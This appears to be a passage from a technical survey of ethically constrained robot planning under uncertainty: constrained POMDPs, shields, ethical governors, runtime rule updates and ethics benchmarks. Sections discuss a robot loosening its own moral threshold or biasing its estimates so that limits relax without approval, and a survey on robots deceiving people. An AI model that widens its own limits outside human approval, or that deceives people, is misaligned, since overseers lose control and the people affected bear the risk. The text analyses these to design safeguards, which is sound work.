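In Armstrong's Cake or Death dilemma, the agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is ethical and that killing people is. Baking a cake is worth 1 if baking is right, killing three people is worth 3 if killing is right, and the wrong choice is worth 0. Baking without asking which is right has an expected value of 0.5, and killing without asking has an expected value of 1.5. Asking loses no value and always gets a true answer, which the agent can then act on, so asking first has an expected value of 2.

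In the Burning Room, a person sends a robot to fetch an object. If there is a fire, the short route has a 0.7 probability of destroying the robot, and the long route has a 0.05 probability of losing the object. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the robot or the object, and asking carries a penalty of 0.5. The table gives the undiscounted values when there is a fire.

| Policy | Person values the robot more | Person values the object more | Average at even odds |
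|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Short route | −11 | 6.5 | −2.25 |
| Ask, then choose | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask if there is a fire and take the short route without asking if there isn't. But at even odds, their own figures slightly favour the long route without asking. Asking is best only if the chance that the person values the object more is between about 63 and 97 per cent. (The values for the short route also make different assumptions. The −11 counts the object as lost whenever the robot burns, and the 6.5 counts it as saved.)

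The patrol robot at the bench could ask its operator which theory to follow. After one distress report, a reliable answer, with no penalty for asking, would lower the expected penalty from 2.33 to 0.99. Another look at the person would lower it to 0.72, so the robot would gain more from learning about the person than from learning which theory to follow. After that look, both theories agree, so the robot no longer needs to ask. However, the calculation weights the penalties by credence, so it has the same problem with units as before. A hidden utility function lets the robot learn which theory is right, but the robot still needs a common scale to decide what to do in the meantime.

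The model also depends on a teacher who knows the answer, and Abel and colleagues list disagreement between teachers as an open problem. If the security office and the student union give different answers, the POMDP can treat one as mistaken, but it can't represent a pluralist's view that both are reasonable.

Knoks and Slavkovik credit the approach with a clear moral standard, since the true utility function determines which acts are right. They have several objections to Cake or Death:

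- In the state where killing is ethical, the model implies that killing three people is the morally best thing to do.
- The policy that the agent learns is moral only incidentally, because the agent chooses it for its expected reward.
- The agent has no goal except to act morally, whereas a real robot also has a job.

The objection about expected reward seems the weakest, since the reward in this model is moral value and the agent can only act on the evidence it has. It is fair to object that the agents in the examples have no task, but designers could put the task in the reward and limit the expected moral penalty, as in a constrained POMDP.

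The objection about killing is serious, even though the example is deliberately silly. If nobody is available to ask, killing has a higher expected value than baking once the agent's credence that killing is right exceeds 25 per cent. With larger stakes, a much lower credence would be enough. Designers can prevent this by keeping some prohibitions out of the hidden utility function. If they forbid states in which the robot has killed someone, neither an operator's answer nor a change in credence can make killing the best available action.

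## Adapting during operation without loosening the constraints

A patrol robot has to adapt to its surroundings even if its designers have made some prohibitions impossible for it to change through learning. Workers may close a path, rain may blur the camera, or a person who seemed to be asleep may call out. Four things can change in response, but the robot shouldn't be free to change all of them.

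| What changes | Example at the bench | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| The belief | A distress report raises it from 0.10 to 0.47 | The robot, after every observation |
| The plan | Look again instead of passing | The robot, within the ethical requirement |
| The model | At night the sensor flags half of all sleepers | Engineers, or the robot within bounds that they set |
| The ethical requirement | A new penalty, tolerance or forbidden state | The people who approved it |

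Credences in moral theories and adjustable character settings belong in the last row, because changing them changes the standard the robot has to meet. A change to the plan or the model can have the same effect as a looser requirement, even if the tolerance stays the same.

### Replanning under a limit

Offline methods compute a whole policy before the robot starts work. An online planner works out only the next action, starting from the current belief, and plans again after each observation. A common method, partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), simulates many possible futures and stores the results in a tree of actions and observations. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, added a cost limit τ to this search. Their planner repeats four steps until its time runs out:

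1. Draw a possible state from the belief, such as "needs help".
2. Simulate a future from that state. At each point in the tree, take the action with the highest value of Q_R − λQ_C, plus a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried. Q_R and Q_C are the action's average total reward and cost so far, and λ is a price per unit of cost.
3. Add the simulated reward and cost to the averages along the path.
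4. Adjust the price to max(0, λ + α(Q_C − τ)), where Q_C is the cost of the action that now looks best at the start of the tree and α is a step size.

Adjusting the penalty is called dual ascent. On the route to the library, the limit is 0.04 people woken per trip, and the passage wakes 0.1 on average. Suppose the penalty starts at 20 minutes per person woken and the step size is 50. The passage then counts as 6 minutes and the pond path as 7, so the planner chooses the passage. This exceeds the limit by 0.06, so the planner raises the penalty by 3. After four such increases the penalty is 32. The pond path is now better, and the planner lowers the penalty by 2. At 30 the routes tie, and the planner mixes them so that the expected number of people woken equals the limit. The robot then takes the passage on 40 per cent of trips, as it did under the linear program.

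Lee and colleagues warn that cutting off every branch whose estimated cost is above the limit, though simpler, can make the robot too cautious. Early estimates come from few simulations, so an inaccurate one may rule out an acceptable plan.

After acting, the robot plans again with whatever tolerance remains. Jamgochian carries it forward by subtracting the expected cost of the last action:

τ′ = max(0, τ − C(b, a)) / γ

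A tree search also offers another way, which Lee and colleagues describe. The tree already holds the cost that the old plan expected after each observation, so the new limit can simply be that amount. (Their printed algorithm instead subtracts expected costs, whatever the robot observes.)

The two methods can give very different limits. In the earlier case with a tolerance of 1, the plan has a penalty of 0 after one observation and 2 after another that is equally likely. If the robot has incurred no penalty yet, subtraction leaves a limit of 1 in both cases. Reading the limit from the tree gives 0 after the first observation and 2 after the second, which keeps the original plan intact but still allows the higher penalty. For a moral limit, subtraction seems the better choice, although the robot may then abandon a plan halfway through and lose reward.

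### Expected or actual penalties

Suppose the robot has a tolerance of 1 for the night, ignoring discounting. After one report of no distress, it passes someone it believes has a 0.024 probability of needing help. The expected penalty is 0.24, so 0.76 of the tolerance remains. If a guard later finds that the person needed help, the actual penalty was 10, ten times the tolerance. If the person was only resting, the actual penalty was 0 and the full tolerance remains.

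When the model is correct, both ways of charging use the same amount of tolerance on average, but the robot behaves very differently under each. A robot that charges expected penalties can pass four people in this way and must then do something else, such as look again or call a guard. A robot that charges actual penalties can keep passing people until it learns of a mistake, which may never happen. After 40 passes, there is a 62 per cent chance that it has left at least one person in need, yet its record may still show a full tolerance. If it does learn of a mistake, its tolerance is used up and it cannot take even a tiny risk for the rest of the night.

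Charging expected penalties is therefore the safer default. Engineers should still receive the actual outcomes so they can check the model.

The robot could also revise old charges as evidence arrives. If it hears a distress signal from the bench just after passing, its belief about that person rises to 0.165 and the charge rises from 0.24 to 1.65. This averages out correctly too, and it makes the robot respond to bad news without waiting for proof. (In this case it should also turn round.)

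In simulation, the actual cost of a run can differ greatly from the expected cost. In *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) ran Lee and colleagues' planner on a version of the tiger problem with a cost limit of 0.9. The average cost was 0.66, but 59 per cent of runs exceeded the limit.

### One price for every situation

Stocco and colleagues trace part of this problem to the penalty weight λ, which is the same throughout the search tree. A low weight favours risky plans and a high weight favours overly cautious ones, so the search can miss a plan that should be cautious at first and take more risk later. In the tiger problem, λ settled at a low value, and the agent often opened a door without listening first.

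Their remedy gives each point in the tree its own penalty weight, which rises or falls according to the tolerance remaining there. In the tiger problem, this cut the share of runs over the limit from 59 to 27 per cent, but the average reward fell from −4.83 to −16.17. In a navigation problem, the share fell from 10 to 2 per cent with little loss of reward. Separate weights didn't help with a simulated carbon store where the limit on leaks was zero. Eight of ten runs leaked with a single weight and nine of ten with separate weights, although the amounts were tiny.

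A penalty is a poor way to enforce an absolute prohibition, and the search can also stop too early. Jamgochian notes that dual ascent meets the limit only as the number of simulations grows without bound, so a robot that must act after half a second has no guarantee of meeting it.

His answer is to plan with larger building blocks called options, which are ready-made controllers with rules for when they may start and when they stop. If each option the planner picks has an expected penalty within the remaining tolerance, the whole plan stays within the limit, however briefly the planner searched. The two-node controller for the bench could serve as such an option. Its expected penalty is about 0.26, so a robot with a tolerance of 1 could use it for three people but not for a fourth. It would then need an option with no penalty, such as handing over to a guard. The guarantee still applies to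 expected penalties, and it depends on the accuracy of the designers' figure for each option.

### Checking each action before it happens

A separate program that can veto actions doesn't depend on how well the planner has searched. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, designed for armed military robots, sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. It turns sensor data into statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and compares them with lists of prohibitions and obligations. The governor allows a lethal action only if it breaks no prohibition and some obligation requires it. In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack.

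Consequence engines predict what each action would lead to and pick the one that does the least harm under fixed rules. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, include an "embedded Consequence Engine" in their diagram of a robot arm's controller. The method they tested doesn't predict physical outcomes, though. A small language model reads a description of the task and estimates the probability p that it is unethical. The program then computes

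risk = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2v

where m is the larger of the probabilities for "ethical" and "unethical", and v is the variance of the two. If the risk reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose.

The model classified about 73 per cent of the validation examples correctly but missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, nearly a third. The formula is also odd because v is largest when the model is most certain, which partly cancels the uncertainty term. At the bench, the description "drive past the person" would get the same score whether the belief was 0.024 or 0.88. A safe pose also doesn't help someone who is ill.

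The main objection to checking one action at a time is that the robot can enter a place it has no acceptable way to leave. If a lane behind the library is too narrow to turn round in and ends at a flight of steps, a governor would let the robot enter, then block it from taking the steps, leaving it stuck. A consequence engine would avoid this only if it simulated far enough ahead to reach the steps.

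### Shields computed in advance

A shield partly addresses this objection because its designers identify the dead ends before the robot starts operating. In *Compositional shield synthesis*, a 2025 work on learning agents, a shield that blocks a list of forbidden states also blocks every state from which the agent can no longer avoid a forbidden one.

With partial observability, the shield works on the set of states that the robot can't rule out, called the support of its belief. A support is "winning" if some policy starting from it is certain to avoid the forbidden states and eventually reach the goal. The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow is also winning. In the library example, it blocks the turn into the dead-end lane, and if the robot can't tell that lane from the one beside it, the shield blocks the turn until an observation rules out the dead end.

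The goal matters here because a shield that only forbade falling down the steps would let the robot into the lane, since the robot could avoid falling by standing at the top forever. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, point out that shields that only forbid may block every action, so they include the goal.

Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, added shields to POMCP in two ways. One method checks only the robot's next action, and the other also checks every action in the simulated futures. The table shows averages over ten runs, using shields that the researchers computed room by room and then combined. The robot never entered an unsafe state with either method.

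| Problem | Unsafe states, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, next action checked | Reward, all simulated actions checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 9 × 9 grid | 1.9 | 974 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuelling, 12 × 12 grid | 192.1 | −199 | −248 | 934 |
| Rock sampling, 9 × 9 grid | 1.9 | 1,008 | −119 | 540 |

When the shield checked only the next action, the robot stayed safe but performed badly in two of the three problems. The planner based each action's value partly on futures that the shield would later forbid, so the robot kept starting routes it couldn't finish. A shield that looks ahead therefore doesn't necessarily stop the planner from being short-sighted. Checking the simulated futures as well removes most of this loss in performance and adds little computing time per step.

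Sheng and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the guarantee. POMCP represents a belief by a sample of possible states, and the shield can't protect the robot from an unsafe state that the sample misses. A sample of 10,000 would miss a state with a probability of 1 in 100,000 about 90 per cent of the time.

A more basic limit is that a shield ignores how likely each possible state is. Carr and colleagues rely on the result that two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both not. The support never changes at the bench, so a shield treats beliefs of 0.024 and 0.88 alike. This is the zero-risk reading again, and if the designers forbid both abandoning people and waking them, no support that includes both possibilities is winning. Shields suit prohibitions that the robot can be certain of keeping, such as staying off the steps, but the bench case requires some tolerance for risk.

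Carr and colleagues also found that agents trained with a shield stayed safe after the researchers gradually removed it, so designers could switch off a shield that is too cautious. This is reasonable when an accident would only be a nuisance, but it would leave a moral prohibition with no guarantee beyond the agent's good behaviour so far.

### When the robot updates its model

A shield depends only on which events are possible, not on how likely they are. It remains valid if ice makes the robot slip twice as often on a path where the model already included slipping, but its guarantee no longer holds if ice makes the robot slip where the model treated slipping as impossible.

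One response is to rebuild the shield as the robot gathers experience. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler et al., 2022) describes a method by Pranger and colleagues that updates the transition probabilities from observed behaviour and computes new shields at regular intervals. Robots can also learn a POMDP while they plan with it. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018) extends POMCP so that the planner can weigh the information an action provides about the model against its immediate benefit.

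A robot that corrects its model usually meets the requirement better. If it learns that its sensor flags half of all sleepers at night, it will wake fewer of them, even though the penalties and the tolerance stay the same.

But learning can also loosen a limit by accident. Suppose the patrol robot estimates how many people on benches need help by counting the cases it has confirmed. It approaches everyone its sensor flags and passes the rest. Over many nights, ten in every 100 people need help, but the robot confirms only eight because it passes the other two. If it counts everyone it passed as fine, it will lower its estimate from 10 per cent to 8. The expected penalty for passing someone after a report of no distress then falls from 0.24 to 0.19, so a tolerance of 1 lets the robot pass five people instead of four.

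Engineers can reduce this risk by sending a guard to check a random sample of the people the robot passed. They can also let the robot raise its estimate of need by itself but require a person to approve any reduction.

### New rules for a running robot

Sometimes the requirement itself has to change. A care home may admit a resident with different needs, or the campus may find that a rule has an unwanted effect. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, a system that lets social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules change during operation. Experts write the rules, software turns them into a formal model, and a separate program evaluates the model while the robot works. When the experts add or remove a rule, they upload a new model without altering the rest of the robot's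 software.

Their example is a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre. It has nine rules. Each has a default, and most have one or more exceptions. One of them covers training sessions:

- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after a minute.
- Unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case encourage them.
- Unless the robot has already encouraged them, in which case ask how they want to go on.
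- Unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case stop the session and alert a nurse.

In 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, the system always produced the action that the rules required. It added an average of 76 milliseconds (range 63 to 104) between a change in conditions and the robot's response. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of this. Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of exceptions and defaults, but stayed small for rulebooks of realistic size.

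These delays would hardly matter for a robot at a bench. The tests show less about ethics than the perfect score suggests, because the researchers supplied the conditions directly and the robot didn't have to perceive anything. They also didn't change any rules during a test, although being able to do so is the system's main attraction. The score measures whether the robot follows its rules, which may be poor ones. For example, an exception in the formal model applies only if all the earlier ones do too, so a patient who has done every repetition and is in pain gets the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues explain that the order is meant to avoid needless interruptions, and that the robot's ordinary software should handle severe problems.

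This structure also means that adding text to a rule can weaken it. If someone appended "unless the nurse is busy, in which case do nothing", the new line would override the alert whenever the nurse was busy. A reviewer who checks only for deleted rules would miss it. The software checks for contradictions, such as orders to open and close the same door, but this line doesn't create one.

Who may upload a change therefore matters as much as how fast the robot applies it. Arkin's design stores the laws of war in long-term memory, which nobody can alter without two-key permission, and the rules for a single mission in short-term memory. A campus could similarly let any guard tighten a rule on the spot but require the people who approved the rules to agree before anyone loosens one.

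If a planner keeps a running total, lowering its tolerance during operation can put the robot over a limit that didn't exist when it acted. This would happen if the designers cut the tolerance from 1 to 0.5 after the robot had used 0.72. The robot can't undo the risks it took, so the sensible course is to treat the remaining tolerance as zero, switch to an option with no penalty, and record which limit was in force for each decision.

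### Limits that adjust themselves

Some planners move a limit without asking anyone. ConstrainedZero, an algorithm from 2024, adjusts its threshold for the probability of failure during the tree search. It uses adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that moves a threshold up or down according to recent errors. A robot could apply the same kind of rule to its own record on patrol:

δ′ = δ + η(α − f)

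The robot may pass a person only if its belief that they need help is at most δ. Here α is the failure rate the designers accept, η is a step size, and f is 1 if the person the robot passed needed help and 0 if not.

Suppose δ starts at 0.05, α is also 0.05, and η is 0.01. Each pass without a known failure raises δ by 0.0005, and each known failure lowers it by 0.0095. After 100 passes without a known failure, δ reaches 0.10, which equals the robot's belief before it takes a reading, so it may now pass people without taking one. If nobody tells the robot about its failures, this happens even if it has left several people in need.

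Perfect feedback doesn't solve the problem. A robot that passes only after a report of no distress fails in 2.4 per cent of its passes. The rule uses the designers' 5 per cent maximum as a target, so it loosens the threshold until failures approach that figure.

Whether the adjusted limit still has approval depends on what people agreed to. If they accepted a long-run failure rate of 5 per cent, and understood that the threshold would move to achieve it, the robot is following their decision. If they decided that the robot must never pass anyone with more than a 5 per cent chance of needing help, it breaks that rule the first time it acts on a higher threshold. The person on the bench has good reason to prefer the fixed limit, since their risk shouldn't rise just because the last hundred people didn't need help.

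Conformal methods can also adapt to data without changing the requirement. *Enhancing Safety and Trustworthiness for Autonomous Agents Under Uncertain Effects* (Sheng, 2024) uses them to identify regions where other moving agents are likely to be, and plans a path around those regions that is safe with a stated probability. If predictions get worse, the regions can grow while that probability stays the same.

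Designers could let the robot tighten a moral threshold automatically but not loosen it. The robot would lower δ after a failure, and only a person could raise it again, never above the approved value. A run of failures might then leave the robot unable to pass anyone, but it would also alert someone with the authority to decide what to do.

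## How patrol and service robots are tested for ethical behaviour

A patrol robot can stay within its tolerance all night by its own count and still leave several ill people on benches. Testers who want to know whether it has behaved well have four questions to answer, and a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others:

- Does the policy meet its formal constraint, according to the robot's own model?
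- Does it meet the constraint in the true states that the robot encounters?
- How much of the task does compliance cost?
- Do people think that the robot's behaviour is right?

Svegliato and colleagues used driving simulations to measure whether the car complied with the constraint and how much the constraint reduced task performance. The car always knew its true state. In a simulation with hidden states, such as the patrol that Lu and colleagues used, the simulator holds the true state that the robot lacks, so researchers can count actual violations. But if the simulator generates sensor readings from the planner's own observation function, the robot's beliefs will be right on average, however bad the real sensor is. A useful test therefore simulates a different sensor from the one in the planner's model.

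### One policy with three sensors

Suppose the patrol robot takes one reading at each bench, approaches if the reading indicates distress, and passes by otherwise. Its model gives an expected penalty of 0.38 per encounter, below the tolerance of 0.5, so the policy meets the constraint. The table shows the policy's results over 100 encounters, ten of them with people who need help, assuming each approach takes five minutes.

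| Result per 100 encounters | Sensor as modelled | Sensor flags half of all sleepers | Sensor misses half of those in need |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in need left behind | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sleepers disturbed | 9 | 45 | 9 |
| Average penalty per encounter | 0.38 | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| Minutes spent on approaches | 85 | 265 | 70 |

The robot computes an expected penalty of 0.38 in all three cases, so all three would pass a check against its model. Only the robot whose sensor matches the model meets the tolerance. The robot that flags half of all sleepers does worse than one that never stops for anyone, which would have an average penalty of 1.00.

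The sensor that misses people in need is more worrying because its failures are hard to detect. The robot disturbs no more sleepers than it should and finishes its patrol a little sooner. An operator who counts approaches would quickly notice a rise from 17 in 100 to 53, but would need about 600 encounters to distinguish a drop from 17 to 14 from ordinary variation. Even then, the sensor might not be faulty, since a working one would also flag 14 people in 100 if only about 6 per cent of them needed help. The robot's log of reports isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, so somebody has to find out whether at least some of the people on the benches actually needed help.

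Testers can do this with actors. If they copied the real mix of one person in need for every nine at rest, they would need about 600 staged encounters to show, with a margin of two standard errors, that a true penalty of 0.38 is below 0.5. Most of the uncertainty comes from the few people in need, so staging equal numbers of each and reweighting the results reduces the total to about 250. To support the stricter claim that the robot misses at most one in 1,000 people in need, with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 3,000 staged emergencies without a miss. An actor who clutches his chest may also be easier to detect than a person who is quietly losing consciousness.

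An average detection rate can hide poor performance for some groups. Suppose the sensor relies partly on speech, and 80 per cent of the people on campus speak the language in its training data. If it detects 90 per cent of the people in need who speak that language and 40 per cent of those who don't, it detects 80 per cent overall, as the model assumes. The robot meets its tolerance but leaves behind six in ten of the people in need who don't speak the language. A tester would find this only by checking the groups separately.

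### Telling a bad sensor from a bad policy

One way to find out why a robot left someone in need is to replay the encounter and give the robot the true state. If the robot now approaches the person, it lacked information, and a better sensor or another look would have helped. If it still passes, perhaps because its ethical constraint has a generous tolerance that lets it save time by not stopping, a better sensor would not have helped.

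Mahmud and colleagues (2024) developed a related method for explaining POMDP agents, Sequential Information Probing, which UMass Amherst's *Research* page summarises. It measures how having or lacking information about the state affects an agent's actions, so that people can tell actions that gather information from actions that serve the goal directly. In a bench test, a robot with a good reason to look again should stop looking once it has the true state. If it continues, it may be looking only because the designers put no penalty on delay.

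The same page describes work by Rabiee and colleagues. Their robots learn before deployment to predict their own perception errors, then learn during deployment where these errors will make a task fail. They tested this in simulation and on a real robot among hard-to-see obstacles. A patrol robot could use such predictions to switch to a more pessimistic observation function under a broken street lamp. Engineers would have to supply cases where the robot passed someone who was ill, because it may never learn of them.

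### A drone that recognised bystanders and ignored them

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) can test an autonomous system's decision-making separately from its perception. It runs the system through many variations of a scenario in a photorealistic simulator. Testers can let the system interpret the camera images itself or replace its vision with the simulator's own record of the scene, either perfect or deliberately degraded. REBAR therefore includes hidden states, and testers can control how much of them the system sees.

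The project, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, starts from five principles that the Defense Innovation Board recommended in 2019, which say that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Diller and colleagues break these down into 43 attributes, then 121 kinds of behaviour, then 135 things that a program can measure in the simulator's logs. For example, a drone passes the vehicle-detection test if it detects the vehicle with a confidence above 0.35 in at least half of the camera frames that contain one.

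Diller and colleagues tested a military quadrotor that ran a simple search program. The drone received a rough location for a target such as a mobile radar, flew there, swept the area in parallel lines and marked what it found. Across 215 configurations, the researchers varied the direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, and the number and closeness of civilians. The drone was good at detecting objects and at telling military targets from civilian bystanders, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in the easy configurations. The researchers conclude that it should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be present.

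The drone could recognise bystanders, so a better camera would probably not have helped. Diller and colleagues list three conditions for engaging a target, which are high confidence in the detection, sightings from several angles and consistent labels from one frame to the next. All three concern only how sure the drone is about the target, not who is standing beside it. A constraint of the kind used in ethically compliant systems might well have fixed this, for instance by forbidding the drone to mark a target while its belief that a bystander is nearby exceeds some threshold. The result comes from one basic program, so it demonstrates the test more than it establishes anything about drones, but it is a clear case of high task success with poor regard for people.

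REBAR gives each trial an "ethical difficulty" from 0 to 100, which depends on factors such as fog, rain, altitude and time of day. "Ethical difficulty" is an odd name, because most of these factors make it harder to see, and fog doesn't make the choice between a mission and a bystander any harder once the drone knows the bystander is there. A trial is rated only as difficult as its easiest factor. In the example settings for detecting vehicles, a flight at the greatest altitude in the thickest fog scores 10 if it isn't raining, the same as a flight on a clear day at noon. Diller and colleagues chose this rule so that a success never certifies a system for more than it has shown. That aim is reasonable, but the rule discards most of the information a hard trial could provide.

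Because of how the scores combine, a system can even score higher by failing a measurement. Its score for an attribute is the lowest difficulty among the measurements it passed, and failed measurements are left out. In the worked example, a drone that passes measurements with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80 scores 30. On another run it fails the easiest one, and its score rises to 50. The failure does lower a separate confidence figure from 100 to 66 per cent, but anyone who compared systems by score alone would prefer the one that failed.

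Diller and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the breakdown of principles to a new task takes a lot of work by people who know both robotics and the task's field. They also note that simulation cannot test some things, such as whether a physical kill switch works.

### Tests without hidden facts

Many tests of moral behaviour leave out uncertainty about the facts. Rosen and colleagues model the task in MoralityGym, their trolley-style benchmark, as an MDP, so the agent never has to decide whether anyone is really on the track. Its observation can include everyone's position, how many people are at each spot, whether anyone has been harmed, how each lever is set and whether the trolley is moving. Researchers could add uncertainty by configuring the observation to leave out some people or objects.

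The way MoralityGym scores a policy is still useful, and it shows what a strict ranking does to a measurement. Each norm i gets a value Mᵢ between 0 and 1 for how well the policy follows it. The total score is a weighted average:

M = Σᵢ wᵢ Mᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The lowest norm has a weight of 1. The weight of each higher norm is

(sum of all the lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference in Mᵢ that counts, for example 0.01. With two norms, the higher one therefore has a weight of 200. In one scenario, the agent can do nothing and let five people die, flip a switch so that three die instead, or push one person onto the track to save the five. The scores depend on whether the designers rank avoiding personal harm above or below minimising deaths.

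| Action | Deaths | Score with personal harm ranked first | Score with deaths ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

With personal harm ranked first, flipping the switch saves two lives and raises the score by 0.002. The gain is small by design, because no improvement on a lower norm should outweigh a noticeable lapse on a higher one. But by default the software estimates each Mᵢ from only 100 episodes, and one accidental push among them lowers the score by about 0.01, twice the difference between five deaths and none. Random error on the top norm can therefore outweigh any difference on the lower norms, so testers should look at each norm separately before they compare totals.

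The weights also work badly in the bench scenario, where some errors are unavoidable. Suppose the designers rank "never leave someone in need" above "never disturb a sleeper", with β at 0.01. The robot then scores best by approaching whenever it believes the probability that the person needs help is above 1/201, or about 0.005. After one report of no distress, that probability is 0.024, so the robot would still score best by waking the person. It could move on only after three such reports in a row.

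A competition at the 2021 RO-MAN robotics conference used everyday dilemmas. According to Mila's *Jimin Rhim* page, entrants programmed a simulated TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm, to deliver items to people in a home. Some requests were ethically sensitive, such as an underage family member asking for an alcoholic drink. The organisers wanted solutions to reflect the views of several stakeholders. The drink request would be a good test of planning under partial observability if the robot were unsure who was speaking or whom the drink was for. The robot could then gather information by asking "who is this for?", just as it could by taking another look at the bench, although a teenager would have a reason to lie.

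Robots that run on language and vision models need different tests, because they often have no explicit list of states or penalties to inspect. ASIMOV, which Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, presents such models with descriptions or pictures of situations and checks whether they recognise undesirable actions. Diller and colleagues cite it among earlier work on guardrails and benchmarks, which they think has focused more on areas such as functional performance and building datasets than on how a system behaves in context. Such a test can involve hidden facts, since a picture can be ambiguous. But a model that correctly answers "should the robot help a person who has collapsed?" may still direct the robot past the bench when its belief that the person there has collapsed is 0.47. To test that, evaluators have to let the model choose between acting and looking again,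 and score its choices over many encounters.

### What people accept

Researchers can use surveys to find out whether people approve of a robot's behaviour, which no calculation can establish. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked about the two test cases that Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner had planned for their robot: deceiving an older adult who is sorting pills and deceiving a child in a game of Connect Four. In the game, the opponent might lose on purpose or let the child cheat. They surveyed 100 members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk and invited 30 ethicists, 22 of whom replied. The public gave their own opinions, while the ethicists said what each of five ethical theories would permit.

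The researchers compared pill-sorting and the game at two levels of performance. The person was frustrated at both levels, and had either made a single mistake or done badly, getting half the pills wrong or losing five games in a row. The table gives the p-value for the difference between the two situations, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if respondents were equally willing to accept deception in both.

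| Standard | One mistake | Poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Public's own opinion | 0.055 | below 0.0001 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.219 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.008 |

When performance was poor, the public and the ethicists (under every theory except social justice) were significantly less willing to accept deception involving pills than deception in the game. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because mistakes with medicine can be dangerous. This explanation is plausible, and it is more consistent with the harm limit than with a flat ban on deception. But the situations also differ in the person's age and the form of deception, so the survey can't show that risk is the reason.

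The ethicists' figures rest on very few people, because the test uses only respondents who accepted deception in one situation and rejected it in the other. For the ethics of care after one mistake, the p-value of 0.031 corresponds to six such experts, all changing their answer in the same direction. The 0.063 for Kantian ethics corresponds to five, so one person's answer separates a significant result from one that isn't. Running twelve tests also makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by twelve, a common and rather strict correction, leaves only three significant results: the public's opinion, utilitarianism and the ethics of care, all for poor performance.

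The ethicists answered "uncertain" when asked what a theory implied 22 per cent of the time about the pills and 38 per cent of the time about the game of Connect Four. Chen and colleagues excluded these answers. Experts had trouble applying the theories, especially to the game, which is a slight problem for designers who hope to encode them.

Respondents also knew everything relevant, including how the person was performing and that the person was frustrated. A robot would have to infer frustration from a face or a voice. A survey about the bench could test whether people make allowances for what a robot can't observe directly. One group would read that the robot received a report of no distress and passed someone who turned out to be asleep. Another would read the same story, except that the person turned out to be ill. If the second group blamed the robot much more, they would be judging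 it by the person's actual condition rather than the report it received. Designers would then need to explain the robot's limits to the public as well as improve its policy.

Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein (2021) surveyed 183 people about the negative side effects of robot vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars, meaning undesirable results that the designers didn't foresee. According to UMass Amherst's summary, respondents would tolerate side effects that didn't threaten safety, though they wanted as few as possible. They were willing to help by giving feedback or rearranging their surroundings, but they would lose trust in a system that didn't improve over time. The questions were about systems that respondents might use themselves. Someone sleeping on a bench didn't buy the patrol robot and has no say in its settings, so they may not be as tolerant of being woken by it at two in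 the morning.

People may also judge a robot differently from a human who does the same thing. Malle and colleagues found in a 2015 experiment that people expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed it more if it didn't. If the same were true in the bench case, the public might want a robot to follow expected penalties more strictly than they would want a guard to. The bench case differs greatly from the experiment's trolley dilemma, though, because the dilemma's outcomes were known, while the person on the bench may not be ill.

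Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied how people judge humans who treat robots well or badly. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had proposed that people condemn cruelty to a robot more than they praise kindness to it. Wang and colleagues gave 146 American adults short stories in which a person's behaviour towards robots ranged over ten levels, from very bad to very good. Each participant read four stories from one level and rated how virtuous the person was and how permissible the action was.

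The ratings didn't confirm Sparrow's idea. Averaged over all four virtues, they ran from about 3.1 for the worst behaviour to 7.9 for the best, almost equally far from the midpoint of 5.5. Wang and colleagues argue instead from the shape of the data, which a cubic curve fitted best, because such curves are symmetrical. But every cubic curve is symmetrical about its own centre, wherever that is, so the shape alone doesn't show that praise and blame balance around a neutral action. The permissibility scale was also unreliable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well answers to related questions agree, was only 0.288 for its three questions, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

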